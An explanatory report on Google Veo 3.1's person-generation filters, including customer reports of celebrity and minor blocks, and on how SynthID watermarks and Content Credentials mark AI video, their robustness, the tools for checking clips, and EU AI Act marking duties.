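Other reports suggest that the type of input matters. A children's educational channel wrote in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video, minors)* that it could generate its cartoon children from text but not from images, and that text alone didn't keep the characters consistent between scenes. The Gemini API's general rule likewise allows all ages for text input but only adults for image input. Google Cloud's Child rule doesn't distinguish between text and image input, so its documentation doesn't explain why the text requests worked.

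#### A synthetic adult mistaken for a real person

In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 (Vertex AI)*, a company that makes marketing videos reported that Veo rejected its AI-generated presenters with a Celebrity code. The company described the filter as one for "realistic person likeness" and asked for `allow_all`, which wouldn't help because that value concerns age. Staff again referred the company elsewhere.

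The Celebrity rule should apply only if a presenter looks like a prominent person. Google doesn't say how close the resemblance has to be, or what happens if it is accidental. A strict filter makes it harder to disguise a copy of a celebrity as an invented face. But if the filter blocks presenters who resemble nobody famous, it protects no one, and the customer has no obvious way to correct the mistake.

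In *Request for Allowlist*, a video platform also reported frequent Celebrity blocks on original characters, including one for the description "woman, pastel hair, bold brows, trendy streetwear, confident smile, energetic posture". Nothing in that text identifies a celebrity. Most of the blocks had code 15236754, which Google's sample message associates with an input image, so the accompanying pictures may have caused them. In *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a user also complained that Google was identifying private people as public ones, after staff had answered the user's first question by quoting the Gemini API's regional limits and general safety notice. These reports make false matches plausible but don't establish how common they are.

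#### A founder's own likeness

A financial company wanted to make training videos and internal messages featuring its founder, who had consented. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, the company reported receiving a Celebrity code for both real photographs and AI-generated versions of him. It was using reference images. According to Google's *Generate videos from references* (October 2026 copy), this feature accepts up to three images of one person and preserves that person's appearance.

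According to the post, the company has more than two million registered users, so its founder could count as prominent, in which case the block follows the rule. Google doesn't explain whether people can authorize the use of their own likeness. Someone's consent to appear in a company video is a strong reason to allow it, but a fraudster could claim the same consent to make a realistic video of a chief executive. Checking the founder's identity once for the whole project would remove much of that risk.

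In their reply, staff doubted that such approval exists, writing that they "don't think there are any programs to disable this block". This conflicts with the allowlist in the Celebrity rule, but staff presented it as only a suspicion and referred the company to its sales representative. The written rule is better evidence that an allowlist exists, though it doesn't show that Google accepts ordinary customers onto it.

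#### A licensed celebrity

The last case concerns Gemini Omni Flash on Google Cloud. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a company described a service it was building that would put an artist in short videos, sometimes with the user. The company said it had a signed license from the artist and the artist's agency covering AI-generated video. The model rejected the artist's photograph before generation, with a message about "prominent individuals" and no support code. The company asked whether a license could ever make a difference, and staff referred it to sales or the Google Cloud forum.

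A photorealistic depiction of an artist clearly falls within Veo's Celebrity category, but it is uncertain whether Veo's rule and allowlist extend to Omni. The Omni sample requests in the October 2026 guide have no personGeneration field, and the missing support code also suggests that the two models handle blocks differently. Google doesn't say whether it accepts licenses as grounds for approval.

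The company has a good argument under the Prohibited Use Policy, which bans deceptive, undisclosed impersonation, because its videos would carry an AI label and have the artist's permission. Approval is difficult for Google because a license may allow some scenes and forbid others, and members of the public would choose what the artist does. Google would therefore need to review the company's controls on its users as well as the contract.

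## How Veo videos are marked as AI-generated

Google marks Veo videos in two ways that viewers cannot see. The SynthID watermark consists of tiny changes to the frames, and Content Credentials are a signed record stored with the file. Compressing or reposting a clip can easily remove the record but leave the watermark, so a later check may find only the watermark.

### How SynthID works

Google DeepMind has explained the image version of SynthID in the most detail. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a copy that looks the same but contains the watermark. The decoder gives any image a detection score, which is higher if the image appears to contain the watermark. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use one watermark for all its models instead of building a new one into each,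 but the encoder slightly changes every image.

The two parts train together. Let x be an image, f the encoder and τ an alteration such as cropping or compression. Training reduces the decoder's errors both on altered images with the watermark, τ(f(x)), and on altered images without it, τ(x). The encoder must also keep within a limit:

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference the researchers allow. A larger ε makes the watermark easier to detect after alterations, but also easier to see.

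After training, the researchers set a threshold that turns the score into a yes or no. They score images without a watermark and choose a value that only a small, fixed share of them exceed (the false-positive rate). The detector can also give no answer when the score is unclear.

The watermark can carry a payload, a hidden message that can help show which model or customer an image came from. In the version the researchers tested, the payload was 136 bits long. SynthID handles detection and the payload separately, so a detector can find the watermark without reading the payload. The paper doesn't specify what a Veo clip's payload would contain.

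Even a low false-positive rate causes many errors at scale. At 0.1%, the rate in the paper's main test, a detector that checks a million unmarked files will wrongly flag about 1,000. If the collection also includes 10,000 marked files and the detector finds nearly all of them, about 1,000 of its 11,000 flags will be wrong. The paper doesn't give the rate for Google's public tools, which may be lower.

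### How well the watermark survives editing

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, against seven other watermarks. They used 10,000 photographs, each 512 by 512 pixels, from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common alterations, including rotation, compression, noise, color filters and overlaid text. In one round they chose the strength of each alteration at random, and in another they used the most severe setting. The table shows the share of watermarked images that the detectors found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

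| Alterations | SynthID-O | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, most severe strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations only, most severe strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These are strong results for ordinary image editing, but the test included no Veo clips or other videos, and SynthID-O may differ from the version Google uses for its own products. The payload was more fragile than the watermark, and under the most severe combinations, the decoder read only 89.46% of its bits correctly. The test also didn't cover deliberate attacks. Researchers have reported ways to weaken or forge invisible image watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible.

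Google has published less about video. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SynthID for video in May 2024 as part of Veo and said that it builds on the image and audio watermarks and covers every frame. In a 2024 description of the technology, Google DeepMind also said that SynthID can scan a video's individual frames. It did not explain in either statement how the detector combines the frames into one result.

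SynthID's results on images can't show how often it works on a Veo clip. An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames. If a detector judged each frame independently, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, about 17% of unmarked clips would have at least one false alarm. The real figure could be far lower, because neighboring frames look alike and a detector can require evidence from many of them. More frames also give the detector more chances to find a real watermark. Compression differs too, since video stores many frames only as changes from the frames around them.

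### What Google Cloud promises for Veo

Google has mostly told Google Cloud customers about the watermark in announcements. When the original Veo came to Vertex AI, TechTarget reported that Google was watermarking every video. Besides Gelman's announcement, a Google Cloud post promoting Veo 3 listed SynthID among the model's "crucial guardrails".

These statements concern versions before Veo 3.1, but Google almost certainly watermarks 3.1 clips too. Gowal and colleagues write that SynthID has to cover all of Google's current and future AI-generated content. In its August 2026 help pages, Google describes SynthID as a tool for content from its AI models and doesn't exclude any version of Veo.

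Customers probably can't switch the watermark off. The May 3, 2026 copy of Google Cloud's list of request settings has no option for SynthID or Content Credentials. For Imagen, by contrast, Google Cloud wrote in December 2025 that it adds the watermark "by default", which suggests that customers may be able to switch it off.

### Content Credentials

Google also adds Content Credentials automatically. According to the July 18, 2026 copy of Google Cloud's page on this feature, Google LLC signs every image or video from a supported model. The record lists "Google Media Processing Services" as the app or device.

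The signature lets software detect later changes. If someone edits the clip with a tool that supports C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, the tool can add its own signed entry and the history remains valid. Even a harmless trim in a program without C2PA support makes validation fail. The record is also easy to lose altogether. Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip metadata by accident and can easily remove it on purpose.

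Under C2PA, an AI-generated video counts as "authentic" if its credentials correctly describe where it came from, so valid credentials don't mean that a video shows real events. The standard also doesn't guarantee that the signer's statements are true, so viewers have to decide whether they trust the signer.

The July 2026 list of supported models has 12 Veo IDs: three for Veo 2, four for Veo 3 and five for Veo 3.1, including Veo 3.1 Lite. It also includes a preview of Gemini Omni Flash. Most of the Veo IDs were out of use by then, but the list still helps people check older clips.

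Google Cloud doesn't say when this support began. It was probably before April 2, 2026, because the list includes preview IDs that Google had told customers to stop using by that date. Google would have had little reason to list them if support had begun later. A Veo 2 clip from April 2025 could still lack credentials, even though its model is on the list.

### Who can check a clip

Google has several checking tools, but not all of them accept video.

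| Tool | Does it accept Veo clips? | What it looks for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Yes | SynthID and Content Credentials | People with a personal or qualifying Workspace account |
| SynthID Detector | Google announced video support in 2025 | SynthID | Trusted testers, as of October 2025 |
| Media Studio in the Google Cloud console | Google documents the check for Imagen images only | SynthID | Google Cloud customers |
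| AI Content Detection API | No, images only | Signs of AI generation in the pixels | Approved customers |
| Content Credentials website | Yes | Content Credentials | The public |

The Gemini app is the most practical way to check a single clip. Android Authority's *Is that video fake?* (2025) reported the launch of video checks on December 19, 2025. The user uploads a clip and asks whether Google AI made it. Gemini checks the picture and sound for SynthID and names the segments where it finds the watermark. Google said in its announcement that Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer, so users should look for an explicit SynthID result rather than rely on the chatbot's general opinion of the clip.

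According to the August 23, 2026 copy of Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a file can be up to 100 MB and must be shorter than 90 seconds. Each user gets about ten video checks in 24 hours, totaling up to five minutes. Search Engine Journal reported that checks for Content Credentials were starting in the Gemini app in May 2026, but Google's page says they weren't yet available on iPhones. These checks support version 2.2 of the format and later, and can't read credentials that an app stores separately from the file.

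The SynthID Detector is a separate web portal. Google's *SynthID Detector* said that video detection would follow within weeks of the launch. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also mentions SynthID checks in Search and Chrome.

Google Cloud's own tools are less useful for Veo. In Google Cloud's August 2025 instructions, an Imagen user uploads a picture to Media Studio and sees a "SynthID detected" badge if it has a watermark. The newer AI Content Detection API analyzes pixel artifacts and noise, rather than SynthID watermarks, to estimate whether an image is AI-generated, including images from other companies' models, according to Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* (May 19, 2026 copy). Google warns customers not to base decisions such as takedowns on this estimate alone. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) presents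 the API alongside the spread of SynthID, which makes the two easy to confuse, and names Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the API's first testers.

A customer could send the API a single frame from a Veo clip, but a positive result wouldn't show that the frame came from Google. A company that produces hundreds of Veo clips a day therefore has no documented way on Google Cloud to confirm that they all carry the watermark.

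### What a result proves

An unaltered download is the easiest to identify. Valid Content Credentials from Google LLC are good evidence that the file came from a Google service and that nobody has changed it since.

If someone then compresses the clip with an ordinary video program, Google expects the SynthID watermark to remain detectable in most cases. Detecting it means that Google's AI probably made or edited at least part of the video, which could still be a real recording with one AI-edited object. The compression will also remove or invalidate the Content Credentials, but this doesn't show that anyone tried to deceive viewers.

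A screen recording is a new file, so the original Content Credentials won't carry over. The watermark may survive because the recording copies the picture, but resizing and compression can weaken it. Google advises people who check screenshots of images to crop them tightly. The same precaution makes sense for video, because a recording may include other parts of the screen. If it shows several clips side by side, a positive result may not show which one came from Google.

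A clip with neither mark could be camera footage, the output of another company's model, or a Veo video that has lost its marks. Google is too confident when it tells users on its help page that a missing watermark means Google AI didn't create or edit the video. Further down the page, it acknowledges that the detector may miss the watermark after many alterations. A negative result also doesn't rule out videos from other companies that use SynthID, because Gemini could recognize only Google's own content in August 2026.

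Google also lists reasons for an unclear result, such as an AI edit that was too small or a picture with too little detail to watermark. A Veo clip of a plain, slowly changing background might have too little detail.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide AI video generators to mark the output in a way that software can read and that makes it detectable as AI-generated. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible.

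The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Veo 3.1 had been generally available since November 2025, so it qualified for the extra time. Loupia (2026) reported in *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* that this period is now over. The law firm William Fry puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

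On June 10, 2026, the Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to help companies comply. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the independent experts who led the drafting, concluded that no single marking method was good enough for video that can spread online. Companies that sign the code must therefore use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata requirement.

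On July 24, Google announced that it was signing the EU's code of practice on AI transparency. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. The European Commission (2026) included Google in its November 18 list of signatories of the section for providers. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

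Veo's two marks match the two the code requires, but the code also covers detection. Signatories must offer a free tool that can check each type of mark, and they must give journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators free access with no limit on requests. The Gemini app wouldn't meet that requirement on its own because it allows only about ten video checks a day. Google would need to give those groups another way to check videos, perhaps through the SynthID Detector.

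Signatories must also make their detection tools interoperable by February 2, 2027, according to PPC Land (2026). One option is a shared detector run by several companies. Massin names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's effort to spread SynthID. These partnerships could make interoperability easier.

A company that offers its own video app built on Veo in the EU may itself be the provider of an AI system. The code lets the company rely on Google's marks, but the company remains responsible for the result. If the app adds a logo to each Veo clip with a tool that doesn't support C2PA, the edit invalidates the Content Credentials and may leave only the watermark.

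Businesses that publish deepfakes also have to label them visibly under Article 50(4). The definition covers realistic video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A company that makes a lifelike Veo video of its founder may therefore need a label even if the founder consented and the file carries both of Google's marks. PPC Land reports that under the code the label has to appear at the start of a video and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. According to William Fry's account of the Commission's guidelines, the extra time until December applies only to machine-readable marking, so the labeling duty has applied since August 2.
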